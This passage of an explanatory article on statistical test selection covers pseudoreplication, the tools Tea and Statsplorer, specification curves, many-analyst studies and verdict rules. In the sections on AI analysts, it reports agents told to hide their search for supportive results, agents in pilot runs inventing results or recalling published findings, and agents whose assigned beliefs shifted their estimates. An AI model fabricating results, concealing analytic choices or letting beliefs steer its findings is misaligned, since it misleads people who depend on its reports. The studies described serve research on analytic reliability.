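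In the extreme case, each person's two readings are identical, so group A contains only five independent values. Welch's test on those five and the 40 others gives a standard error of 5.75, a t of 0.87 on 4.2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.43. With less similar readings, the p-value would usually be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which readings came from the same person. A rank-based test doesn't help, because it also requires independent observations.

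The simplest fix is to average each person's two readings and run Welch's test on 5 people against 40. Whether that is right depends on why there were two, which an analyst may not be able to tell from the ten numbers. If a nurse took both on the same morning to reduce measurement error, averaging makes sense. If one came before the programme and the other after it, averaging would mix untreated and treated readings, and the clinic should look at the change within each person. Zhu mentions a harder case, in which participants have more measurements when their condition gets worse. The number of readings is then related to a patient's health, and the analysis may need to model how the measurements came about.

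In the 1980s article *Expert Systems in Statistics*, Hand pointed out that a statistical program gets information from both the data and the user. The data can reveal an outlier or a curved relationship, but the user has to supply other facts, such as whether a number is a measurement or a code for a category. A program can sometimes use the data to work out what to ask. In Hand's example, a variable that takes only the values 0, 1 and 2 should prompt a question about whether these are codes. Without a patient column, however, the clinic's table contains nothing so obvious to prompt a question about repeated readings.

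Zhu recommends that an agent word the question without technical terms such as "independent" and ask about facts the user knows, such as whether anyone was measured twice or whether some patients share a clinic. A nurse could answer these questions without knowing any statistics. Zhu adds that the answers are evidence about the assumption but do not prove it, and that sometimes nobody available knows the answer.

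### Cells or donors

The experts who asked CellVoyager, the agent for single-cell data, to compare donors instead of cells were objecting to the same error on a much larger scale. If each donor contributes m cells and two cells from one donor have a correlation of ρ, then N cells carry about as much information about the average as N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent cells. With 1,000 cells from each of five donors and a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 cells are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Treating every cell as independent would make the standard error about ten times too small.

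Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Collecting more cells from the same five donors hardly helps, because it adds almost no information about how donors differ.

A developer can build in a remedy once someone has identified the problem. The blog post *large scale cell atlas screening* describes an agent-based system that averages the cells from each donor before it looks for links between gene activity and disease. The developer also lets the agent choose the model's structure based on properties of the data, such as whether there are enough donors. This approach works only if the data show which donor each cell came from.

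Whether to compare donors or cells also depends on the research question. A researcher needs to compare donors to learn whether a disease changes gene activity across people, but would compare cells to learn whether two cell types differ within one donor. So the experts who corrected CellVoyager needed to know what the study was about as well as how the data were arranged.

### Turning the question into a model

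Analysts make many statistical decisions before they choose a test. Jun and colleagues call this process hypothesis formalization, which means translating an idea about the world into a statistical model that a computer can run. To study it, they examined 50 research papers published in 2019, observed 24 people who work with data, and reviewed 20 statistical tools.

They describe two loops that affect each other. In the first, analysts refine the hypothesis by breaking it into smaller claims, considering what causes what, and choosing measurable stand-ins for abstract ideas. In the second, they adjust the model and its settings until the software gives a usable result. A problem in the second loop can send them back to the first, as happened to the census researcher whose model would not converge.

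Jun and colleagues asked their 24 participants what aspects of a person's background are associated with income after high school. One wanted to study privilege, realised they needed something measurable, and settled on parents' income, which raised the question of what counts as low. Another hypothesised that people interested in science and technology earn more. This participant had considered measuring interest by attendance at school clubs, but used degree subject after finding it in the dataset.

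Such decisions limit the choice of test. The subject of a degree is a category and a count of club meetings is a number, so they call for different methods. The dataset recorded income in bands, such as $10,000 to $20,000, with the highest incomes grouped in one open-ended band. Nobody could compute an exact average from these bands, so a test that compares average incomes would need an assumption about where people fall within each one. An expert who is asked only to approve the test has had no say in the earlier decisions that made it suitable or unsuitable.

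Pregibon ran into this problem in the 1980s. In the 1991 talk that Peng quotes, he recalled that few people used the early tools because "context was hard to ignore and even harder to incorporate into software". Developers did not know how much subject knowledge an analysis needed, or when and how analysts used it.

Pregibon thought statisticians were partly to blame. In a discussion recorded by the National Research Council, he gave the example of the Box–Cox method, which looks for a mathematical transformation, such as a logarithm, that makes data easier to model. About the first five pages of the original paper dealt with qualitative questions about when and how to transform data, but programmers implemented only the calculation. Pregibon wanted such routines to require users to enter facts like a variable's units and range, so that they would not transform data without a physical or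 other reason.

### How Tea selects a test

*Tea* (Jun, Daum and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language of the same name. A Tea program specifies the data, the variables and their types, the study design, any assumptions about the data, and the hypothesis, but the user does not have to name a test. The design includes whether the study is an experiment, which variable is the outcome, and whether each participant contributes one observation or several.

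Tea first checks whether the hypothesis makes sense for the variable types. If a user codes two unordered categorical variables as numbers and hypothesizes that one rises with the other, Tea stops with an error. Hand had complained that the statistical packages of the 1980s would return the sum of the code numbers for people's religions.

Tea represents each test as a set of preconditions. Student's t-test requires independent observations, exactly two groups, normally distributed values and equal variances. Welch's t-test does not require equal variances, and the Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks, requires neither equal variances nor normality. The user declares some of these properties, and Tea checks others against the data, using the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality and Levene's test for equal variances. A constraint solver, a program that finds solutions satisfying a set of logical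 conditions, then identifies the tests whose preconditions all hold.

Tea runs every valid test and lists the p-values, the effect sizes and the properties that justified choosing each test. If no test qualifies, it uses the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data to estimate how much a result varies.

The standard deviations in the clinic's table are 12 and 5, so Levene's test would probably reject equal variances. Tea would then exclude Student's t-test and run the Mann–Whitney test, along with Welch's t-test if the readings passed the normality check. That would be a good selection if ten patients took part.

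With five patients and two readings each, the user would have to specify which column identifies the patient. Otherwise, Tea by default treats every row as an independent observation, and would run the same invalid tests. Even with that column specified, none of the tests Jun and colleagues list is suited to comparing five people measured twice with 40 people measured once. The analyst would have to average each patient's readings first, or use a more complex model outside Tea.

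Tea also has two modes for handling user assumptions that fail its checks. In strict mode, the default, it overrides them. For example, if a user declares that a variable is normally distributed and the data fail the normality test, Tea leaves out the tests that require normality. In relaxed mode, Tea issues a warning and accepts the user's assumption. Hand had written that expert statisticians "must have the upper hand" and may insist on a step that the system recommends against, which only relaxed mode allows.

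An expert sometimes has good reason to insist. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that normality tests can miss real problems in small samples and flag trivial ones in large samples. The clinic's ten readings show little about the shape of their distribution, but a doctor may know it from thousands of earlier patients. Jun and colleagues also note that a trained analyst looking at a graph can judge whether a violation matters in their field and may notice other problems. The advantage of the automatic check is that anyone can reproduce it.

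The evaluation of Tea used 12 worked examples from textbooks and treated each book's choice of test as an expert's. Tea selected the same test in nine. In the other three, the data failed a normality check and Tea used a method with fewer assumptions. In all 12, Tea's tests agreed with the textbook about statistical significance.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because in ten of the examples every test that could run on the data gave a p-value below 0.05, including tests whose assumptions the data violated. A program that picked among these tests at random would have reached the textbook's conclusion in those ten examples.

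One of the other two examples compared the same people under two conditions. The correct paired t-test, which uses the difference within each person, gave a p-value of 0.031. Student's test, which assumes the two sets of readings come from different people, gave 0.107. Ignoring the link between readings hid an effect here, because the stable differences between people added scatter that the paired test removes. In the clinic's case, ignoring the link makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

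Jun and colleagues also translated the textbook examples into Tea themselves, so people who understood study design supplied the declarations. They did not test whether a user without that knowledge would declare the design correctly. Tea selects a test from a description of the study, but the user still has to describe the study correctly.

### Statsplorer and choosing after the result

*Statsplorer* (Wacharamanotham, Subramanian and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that needs less input from the user in advance. The user selects variables, sees a graph and clicks on the averages to compare. The program checks normality and equal variances, then runs the suitable test with the most statistical power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real effect. It shows how it chose the test in a decision tree and drafts a sentence for a research report.

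Statsplorer users can open the tree and choose another test. Wacharamanotham and colleagues explain that this might be necessary because Levene's test can react to small departures from normality, especially in a large dataset, so the program may reject equal variances without good cause. But neither of the program's checks would reveal that ten readings came from five people.

This is closer to L3 than L2 on Wang and colleagues' scale, because the program runs a test before the user has approved it. Users therefore see a p-value before they consider an alternative. An analyst who switches from Welch's test to Student's may have a good reason, or may be switching because the p-value of 0.23 was not significant. Tea has a related weakness, since it reports the results of all valid tests together and cannot stop a user from publishing only the most convenient one.

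When the assumptions fail, Statsplorer also tries transformations such as logarithms and square roots and suggests any that solve the problem. This is convenient, but it is close to what Pregibon warned about. The clinic wants to know the difference between average blood pressures in millimetres of mercury. A log transformation changes the comparison to a ratio between typical pressures, so the test may be valid but no longer answer the clinic's question.

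Wacharamanotham and colleagues tested an earlier version on 34 students taking a course in human–computer interaction. Sixteen used it for about 45 minutes, while the other 18 attended a 90-minute statistics lecture. Those who used the earlier version scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test of statistical knowledge, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 12.5. They scored about 10 points higher on questions about choosing a test, but the interval for that difference was from just below zero to 21.

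The version the students used had no decision tree and did not let them choose a test. In interviews, 22 of the 34 said they could not see which test to use when, and 11 wanted more freedom and feedback in choosing. One wanted to name a test and have the program explain why it would not work. These were novices, so experts are not the only people who want to choose, although students have more reason to want explanations than someone who needs a quick answer. Ten of the 16 who used the program before the lecture said they had wanted the right solution, not an understanding of the process.

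### Familiar methods

Analysts may also want to choose the test themselves so they can keep using one they know. Jun and colleagues' study of hypothesis formalization provides some evidence of this. Nine of the 24 data workers in the study spent considerable effort deciding whether they had a "prediction", "classification" or "correlation" problem, and relied on earlier projects to decide. One, a software engineer, described looking for similar patterns from past work and then starting to implement them.

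Jun and colleagues asked participants to specify a statistical model without thinking about how they would implement it. Sixteen listed or summarized steps to carry out, and nine mentioned particular software libraries or functions. Their tools seem to have influenced which methods they considered.

In the clearest case, a research psychologist had planned a linear regression and then found that the dataset recorded income in bands. To run the regression anyway, the psychologist generated artificial income data with a normal distribution, despite knowing that real incomes are not normally distributed. In the interview, the psychologist said that non-normal data were hard to deal with and that their manuscripts had included only a handful of non-parametric tests (methods, such as rank-based tests, that do not assume a normal distribution).

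Software can reinforce such habits. Jun and colleagues reviewed the 20 tools and found that half were specialised for particular kinds of analysis, and that even the broader ones grouped methods inconsistently. Participants who thought of their task as classification went to machine-learning libraries, and the tools did not show them that logistic regression in an ordinary statistics package would have addressed the same problem.

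These participants were not statistical experts, and about half were students or recent graduates. Some may have taken shortcuts that they would avoid in real work. The study therefore does not show how often experts choose a test out of habit. Experts may do so too, or at least their training may influence what they find acceptable. Hand noted that REX treated data analysis as finding and fixing problems until none remained, which seemed particularly alien to behavioural scientists. Part of the hostility to automated analysis may come from such differences between fields.

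Familiarity also has advantages. An analyst who has used a method for years knows what its output looks like when something has gone wrong. A theoretically better method can be riskier for someone who does not know how it fails. This justifies caution about an unfamiliar test, but it does not justify using Student's test on groups with very different scatter when switching to Welch's only requires changing one setting.

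A program that checks assumptions could challenge some habits. The 2019 version of Tea did not include regression, but in strict mode it excluded any test that requires normality if the data failed its normality check. The psychologist's artificial incomes would probably have passed that check, and objecting to them required knowing where the numbers came from.

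## How reasonable choices change the result

Student's test was a poor fit for the clinic's unequal groups. But analysts also face choices where every option is defensible, and these can change the result too. A system that reports one answer has already made these choices, and an analyst can't tell from that answer what the other options would have given.

### From ten choices to a specification curve

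If an analysis involves ten independent choices with two reasonable options each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible analyses, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with three options each. In practice, some combinations make no sense, and many give almost the same result. All of them use the same data, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

Published research often involves more than ten choices. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the choices behind the main claim of each of 324 finance papers. The median paper had 26 choices, with 215 options in total.

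A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices, each called a specification, and reports the spread of results. Since 26 choices give far too many specifications to run, Gao and Xiao's agents varied only the four to eight most consequential choices in each paper, which gave a median of 192 specifications.

A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with their confidence intervals, and marks below each point show which options produced it. A reader can see whether the estimates fall on both sides of zero, how many intervals exclude zero, and whether the marks for one option cluster at one end.

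An analyst of the clinic's original trial, which had 50 patients in each group, could face three choices: whether to use a single blood-pressure reading or the average of three, whether to adjust for age, and whether to compare the pressures at six months or the changes since the start. Both comparisons estimate the same effect, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. In this trial, however, the exercise group happened to start 2.2 points lower. The eight results below are invented and, for simplicity, all have a standard error of 2.4.

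| Estimated drop | 95% interval | Comparison | Reading | Adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.3 to 7.3 | Change since start | Single | Yes |
| 2.8 | −2.0 to 7.6 | Change since start | Single | No |
| 2.9 | −1.9 to 7.7 | Change since start | Average | Yes |
| 3.2 | −1.6 to 8.0 | Change since start | Average | No |
| 4.7 | −0.1 to 9.5 | Six months | Single | Yes |
| 5.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 | Six months | Single | No |
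| 5.1 | 0.3 to 9.9 | Six months | Average | Yes |
| 5.4 | 0.6 to 10.2 | Six months | Average | No |

All eight estimates favour the programme, but only three intervals exclude zero. The choice of comparison accounts for most of the spread in the estimates, since all four analyses of change come first in the table. Adjusting for age moves an estimate by only 0.3 points, but that is enough to turn a statistically significant drop of 5.0 points into a non-significant 4.7. A system that reported only a drop of 5 points with a p-value of 0.04 would describe one row accurately and leave out the other seven.

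The table does not show which row is best. An expert might reject both comparisons and instead adjust the six-month pressure for the starting pressure, an option the table leaves out. This adjustment is usually more precise and would give an estimate between the other two.

In the finance papers, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published direction of the effect, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 50 of the 306 claims about a directional effect, changing a single choice took the claim from holding in at least half of the specifications to holding in no more than a tenth. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome.

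Some of this fragility may come from the agents' reconstructions rather than the papers. When the agents had reproduced a claim's main estimate, the claim kept its direction and significance in 41% of specifications on average, compared with 14% when they had not. Gao and Xiao also warn that a sound study need not survive every specification, because a real effect can lose significance when an option adds noise or changes what the estimate measures.

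### Human teams disagree too

Researchers first measured this kind of spread with many-analyst studies, in which independent teams answer the same question from the same data. One such study asked whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, the question Gu and colleagues later gave to their 13 analysts. Of the 29 teams, 20 found significant evidence of bias. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and values above 1 mean more red cards for darker-skinned players.

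*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a much broader test, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. Disagreement among AI agents should be judged against this level of disagreement among analysts.

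### Different models and different instructions

AI agents make it practical to run such studies as controlled experiments. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* covers 4,946 runs by agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent tested one hypothesis on one of three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, or a long series of US election surveys. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, so agents could not disagree merely because they were measuring different effects.

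They also varied the instructions. One group of agents received a neutral request, a second was told that the hypothesis was probably false, and a third was told that it was probably true. A fourth group had to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend. The fifth had the same task but was ordered to succeed no matter what and to leave the search out of its report.

A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and passed 3,303 of them (67%). The runs that passed still disagreed, with estimates for the election data ranging from negative to positive. The share of "supported" conclusions differed between the most sceptical and the most aggressive instructions by 34 percentage points for the election data and by 66 for the programming trial. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

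The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to search for support, and a little over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, so it may have missed mistakes that it would also make. Not all the variation came from legitimate choices. In pilot runs, some agents invented results, and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data.

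### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a belief alone could change an agent's result. They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 agents started with one belief and 20 with the opposite, producing 160 reports in total. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

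On every question, the reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 72% as much as those of human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes.

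Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its finding. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent picked its final model. For example, two agents saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and welfare support, and each responded in a way that would look reasonable in a report. The one with anti-immigration beliefs noted how consistent the association was, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added controls for them.

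The choice of immigration measure affected the results most. Analyses using the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, and those using the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs used arrivals more often.

An AI reviewer built on a different model found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above come only from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training rated 40 of the reports, and 31 of these won majority approval. Their approval is a fairly weak guarantee, because they saw structured summaries and often disagreed. Still, a reader of a finished report would be in much the same position.

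*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from the same immigration surveys. The researchers ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each with neutral instructions and another 20 times each with a stated anti-immigration belief. The belief affected which methods the agents used, but the average estimate barely changed.

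The two experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no belief, and averaged all the estimates in each run. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, required a long search, and examined the one estimate each agent selected. The experiments also used different models. A stated belief may therefore distort results most when an agent tries many analyses and reports one, which is how someone who wants a single answer would normally use an agent.

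### 150 agents and six market hypotheses

Estimates can vary widely even when nobody suggests what to find. In the $1,558 experiment with ten years of trading records, Gao and Xiao ran 100 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six features of the market for one US stock fund. The table gives the median estimate and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates). The last column names the choice that explained the most variation between agents and the share it explained.

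| Feature of the market | Median trend (% a year) | Interquartile range | Most influential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable price changes are) | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values (17%) |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices on offer) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Realized spread (what traders who supply those prices keep) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades (14%) |
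| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility (how much prices move) | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use (62%) |

The results for volume varied widely because agents defined volume differently. Agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. The fund's price rose over the decade, so the dollar value traded could grow even as the number of shares traded fell. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was no more than 0.25. Someone told only that volume grew by 6% a year cannot tell that counting shares would have shown a decline.

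Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of getting the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of them to change their measure but barely changed the spread of results. Showing them the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread where agents settled on the same type of measure, mostly through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had been identifying the better definition, most would have moved in the same direction.

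### Choices that a checklist misses

A reader could ask an agent to fill in a checklist of its choices, but that only works if it includes the choices that matter. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find the choices in the code. It uses language models to extract each decision from an analysis, group decisions that do the same thing, and identify forks, where analyses answer the same analytic question in incompatible ways. A person settles uncertain cases, and every fork links back to the lines of code behind it.

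Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 AI analyses of the red-card data, all made with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the experiment on models and instructions, and to code from 19 of the original human teams. They found 317 forks. Most were rare, so they looked for pivotal forks, which many analyses reach and where those analyses split substantially between options. They measured the split by the effective number of options, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of analyses taking option i. An even split between two options scores 2, and a 90–10 split scores about 1.2. They counted a fork as pivotal if it scored above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses, and 17 forks qualified.

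The researchers who ran the AI analyses had summarized them with a fixed codebook. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the codebook's eleven main decision points, but 60% of the decision points that analyses used most were not in the codebook. The missing ones included searches for a good model that the agent left out of its final code, and commands that switched off all warnings. Written reports were not a reliable substitute for the code, since ForkSCOPE could recover from them only about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code.

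The decision point most strongly linked to whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis was how to calculate standard errors. This choice can change the p-value without changing the estimated effect, so someone who checks only the size of the effect could overlook it. The link is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the choices at random and some tend to occur together. The number of decision points is also uncertain. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between about 281 and 317, although the common ones were stable.

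### Why agreement between runs proves little

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models on one analysis task, recommends running the same agent many times because identical requests can produce different conclusions. Repeated runs are a good way to discover that an answer is unstable, but they are much less useful for showing that a stable answer is correct.

Suppose each run's estimate equals the true value plus two errors, one shared by all runs of the model and one that varies from run to run. If these errors have variances σₛ² and σᵣ², the average of n runs has an error variance of σₛ² + σᵣ²/n, so more runs shrink only the second term. If both variances equal 1, going from one run to 100 reduces the total from 2 to 1.01, and further runs cannot bring it below 1. The clinic's repeated readings from five people had the same limitation.

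Agents running the same model often make the same analytical choices. In the market experiment, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation (how closely one price change follows the last), while all 50 Opus agents used a different measure, the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range for volume was 1.7 among the Codex agents, down from 10.7 among the Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have seen near agreement and had little reason to suspect that another definition of volume reversed the answer.

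Adding a second company's model helps, but the two models may share habits. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the methods in every pair of analyses from their neutral runs. Claude Code's methods resembled Codex's more than either agent's resembled the human teams'. Codex's methods varied less than the human teams' did, but Claude Code's varied about as much, so agents do not always converge on one approach.

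Gao and Xiao modelled the market experiment on human teams, 58% of which had used an approach based on relative changes. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line instead. The wording of the instructions, which favoured a trend, may be part of the reason. The narrower range was not necessarily worse. Menkveld (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, compared 158 AI estimates with those of the same human teams and found that the AI estimates lacked the humans' extreme negative values, some below −100,000% a year. He considers this difference benign because it removes a bias. The agents' agreement therefore doesn't show whether a missing approach is a blind spot or an avoided mistake.

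### Can anyone trust a single automated answer?

Some of the spread in these experiments came from runs that contained errors, and some came from agents measuring different things, with some counting volume in dollars and others in shares. Most of the disagreement over volume disappears once someone specifies that it means shares. The experiments therefore don't fully support the conclusion that no single automated answer deserves trust, because that conclusion assumes that all the analyses were defensible and addressed the same question.

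If a range of defensible results disqualifies an agent's answer, it also disqualifies an expert's answer from the same data. It is fairer to conclude that trust depends on the question. The agents' estimates of the quoted spread were close together, and 35 agents from another company gave the same median, −6.2% a year. In a separate test on ten published management studies, Gao and Xiao found one whose estimated effect was positive in all 216 specifications, but only 30% of the specifications were significant, and the median effect was about half the published size. A single answer can be reliable about direction and misleading about size, and readers need to see the alternatives to know which parts to trust.

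Better models should make fewer coding errors, but they will not solve this by themselves, because counting dollars is not an error that more skill would remove.

### Can cheap agents map the alternatives?

A more hopeful reading is that agents can show the spread of results better than one expert can. One person rarely has time to run hundreds of specifications, and may think only of familiar ones. For the ten management studies, Gao and Xiao had one agent list options, a second judge which were valid, a third run the analyses and a fourth check the code. The first agent proposed 1,857 options in total, and the second rejected 281 as invalid and marked 624 as questionable. The median cost was $56 a paper.

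This reading assumes that agents identify the options that matter and judge them correctly. Gao and Xiao tested that assumption by repeating the procedure with an OpenAI model. The two versions reached the same overall assessment of six papers and disagreed on four. Three of the disagreements came from the choice of significance test. The fourth arose because the OpenAI model never proposed a control for trends that already differed between the groups. For that paper, the published conclusion held in 46% of the OpenAI model's specifications, compared with 10% in the original version. In each case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an important option made the conclusion look more robust.

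It also assumes that the share of specifications passing the threshold is meaningful. That share depends on which analyses are included, and it is not the probability that the programme works. In the clinic's table, three of eight specifications pass, or 38%. If an agent added a second way of measuring change, such as a percentage, and none of the four new specifications passed, the share would fall to three of twelve, or 25%, although nobody had learned anything new about the patients.

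Miao and colleagues offer a more formal measure, the m-value. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

where the shares come from a large collection of agent-generated analyses that have passed review. A small m-value means that the reported result is unusual among them. The collection for the immigration question held 4,392 analyses, and generating them cost about $100. On the scale of effect sizes, the middle 95% of its estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. For this question, a confidence interval alone would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

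An m-value still depends on which agents generated the collection of analyses and what instructions they had. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with Codex, the ranking of the human teams' results hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the choice of model matters little. But both collections used the same scheme for generating analyses, so both could be missing the same options. An unusual result may also be the correct one. If nearly every agent treated the clinic's ten readings as ten separate patients, an analyst who had learned otherwise from the nurse would get the unusual result.

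## How estimates are turned into a verdict

Two analysts who agree on every estimate can reach opposite verdicts if they use different decision rules. For a single estimate, the rule can be one threshold, such as the clinic's requirement of a p-value below 0.05. A broad hypothesis, such as that exercise improves health, usually produces several estimates. The analyst must then decide how many of them have to point in the same direction, and how clearly, for the hypothesis to count as supported.

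### Six tests of a programme that does nothing

Suppose the clinic measures six outcomes: blood pressure, cholesterol, resting pulse, weight, sleep and mood. It runs one test for each, and counts a result as favourable if the p-value is below 0.05 and the exercise group did better. If the programme does nothing, 5 tests in 100 will be significant by chance, and half of those will favour the exercise group. Each test therefore has a 0.025 chance of a favourable result. Assume for now that the six tests are independent.

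Under a lenient rule, one favourable result is enough for "supported". Each test has a 0.975 chance of not being favourable, so the chance of at least one favourable result is

1 − 0.975⁶ = 0.141

The clinic would endorse a useless programme about 14% of the time. This is a familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among several tests. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes inflation of this rate as regulators' main concern when a trial tests several hypotheses.

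A strict rule might require at least four favourable results out of six. There are 15 ways to choose which four tests succeed and 6 ways to choose five, so the chance is

15 × 0.025⁴ × 0.975² + 6 × 0.025⁵ × 0.975 + 0.025⁶ = 0.0000056

That is about 6 times in a million. The lenient rule produces false support about 25,000 times as often, from exactly the same tests.

But the strict rule also misses real effects. The last two columns of the table cover the case where the programme improves all six outcomes and each test has either a 50% or an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

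| Favourable results required | False support, no effect | Support, 50% chance per test | Support, 80% chance per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 14% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 2 | 0.9% | 89% | 99.8% |
| At least 3 | 0.03% | 66% | 98% |
| At least 4 | 0.0006% | 34% | 90% |
| All 6 | About 1 in 4 billion | 2% | 26% |

If each test has a 50% chance of detecting an improvement, the four-of-six rule would fail about two times in three to give "supported" for a programme that improves all six outcomes. The rule does far worse if the benefit is narrow. If the programme improved only blood pressure and cholesterol, and each of those tests had an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the rule would give "supported" about 2 times in 1,000.

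The clinic could also keep the lenient rule but make each test harder to pass. If it divides 0.025 by six and requires a p-value below about 0.004 on each test, the chance of false support falls back to 2.5%. A test that had a 50% chance of detecting the effect now has about 25%, but the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is still about 82%. According to *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (2026), researchers should make this correction if, and only if, they emphasise some results because their p-values are small. An analyst who picks out the one favourable outcome of six would therefore need to make it.

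Real outcomes are rarely independent. If the exercise group includes more naturally light people by chance, it will probably have lower blood pressure and cholesterol too, so several tests can come out favourable together. In the extreme case, the six tests always agree, and both rules give false support 2.5% of the time because there is effectively only one test. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5 (and they follow a normal distribution), the lenient rule gives false support about 10% of the time and the strict rule about 0.4%. The strict rule is still safer, but its error rate is nearly 700 times what it would be if the tests were independent.

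The rules also test different claims. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* gives the formal names for the two extremes. A union–intersection test rejects the overall null hypothesis if any one test succeeds, and an intersection–union test requires all of them to succeed. The first tests whether the programme improves at least one outcome, and the second tests whether it improves all of them. Either could produce the verdict "The programme improves health".

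### How 73 human teams reached their conclusions

A verdict discards information, but it has uses. In *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims*, Tunç, Tunç and Lakens defend yes-or-no claims, arguing that a theory needs tentatively accepted facts that can count for or against it. The clinic, too, must eventually decide whether to offer the programme. But researchers tend to leave out the rule for reaching a verdict. According to Scienceverse, a project to let computers evaluate hypothesis tests, researchers usually only imply what result would confirm a prediction and rarely specify what would falsify it.

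In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams used surveys that AI agents later analysed, and they had no shared rule for turning their estimates into a verdict. The surveys covered six government responsibilities (jobs, health care, old age, unemployment, income differences and housing), and teams could measure immigration as the stock of immigrants already in a country or the flow of new ones, so most teams fitted at least 12 models. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that this tests several hypotheses rather than one.

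Each team had to judge the hypothesis supported, rejected or untestable with the data. Breznau and colleagues write that teams were "left to their own devices" in deciding what counted as support. Sixteen teams gave separate conclusions for stock and flow, bringing the total to 89. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable.

The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the deviance (a measure of variation suited to categories) in conclusions. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) give a lower figure, 25%, for the rate of significant results. They also report a correlation of 0.55 between supporting the hypothesis and the number of significant results in the predicted direction. Test results were still by far the best predictor they had.

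Reasonable judgment can account for some of the unexplained part. A team may trust its main model more than ten robustness checks, whereas a simple share of tests gives them all equal weight. It may also judge a statistically significant effect too small to matter, or doubt that surveys can answer the question at all. People who want to use the teams' results also face this ambiguity. A later review, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, excluded this dataset because it was unclear which of a team's estimates should represent its answer.

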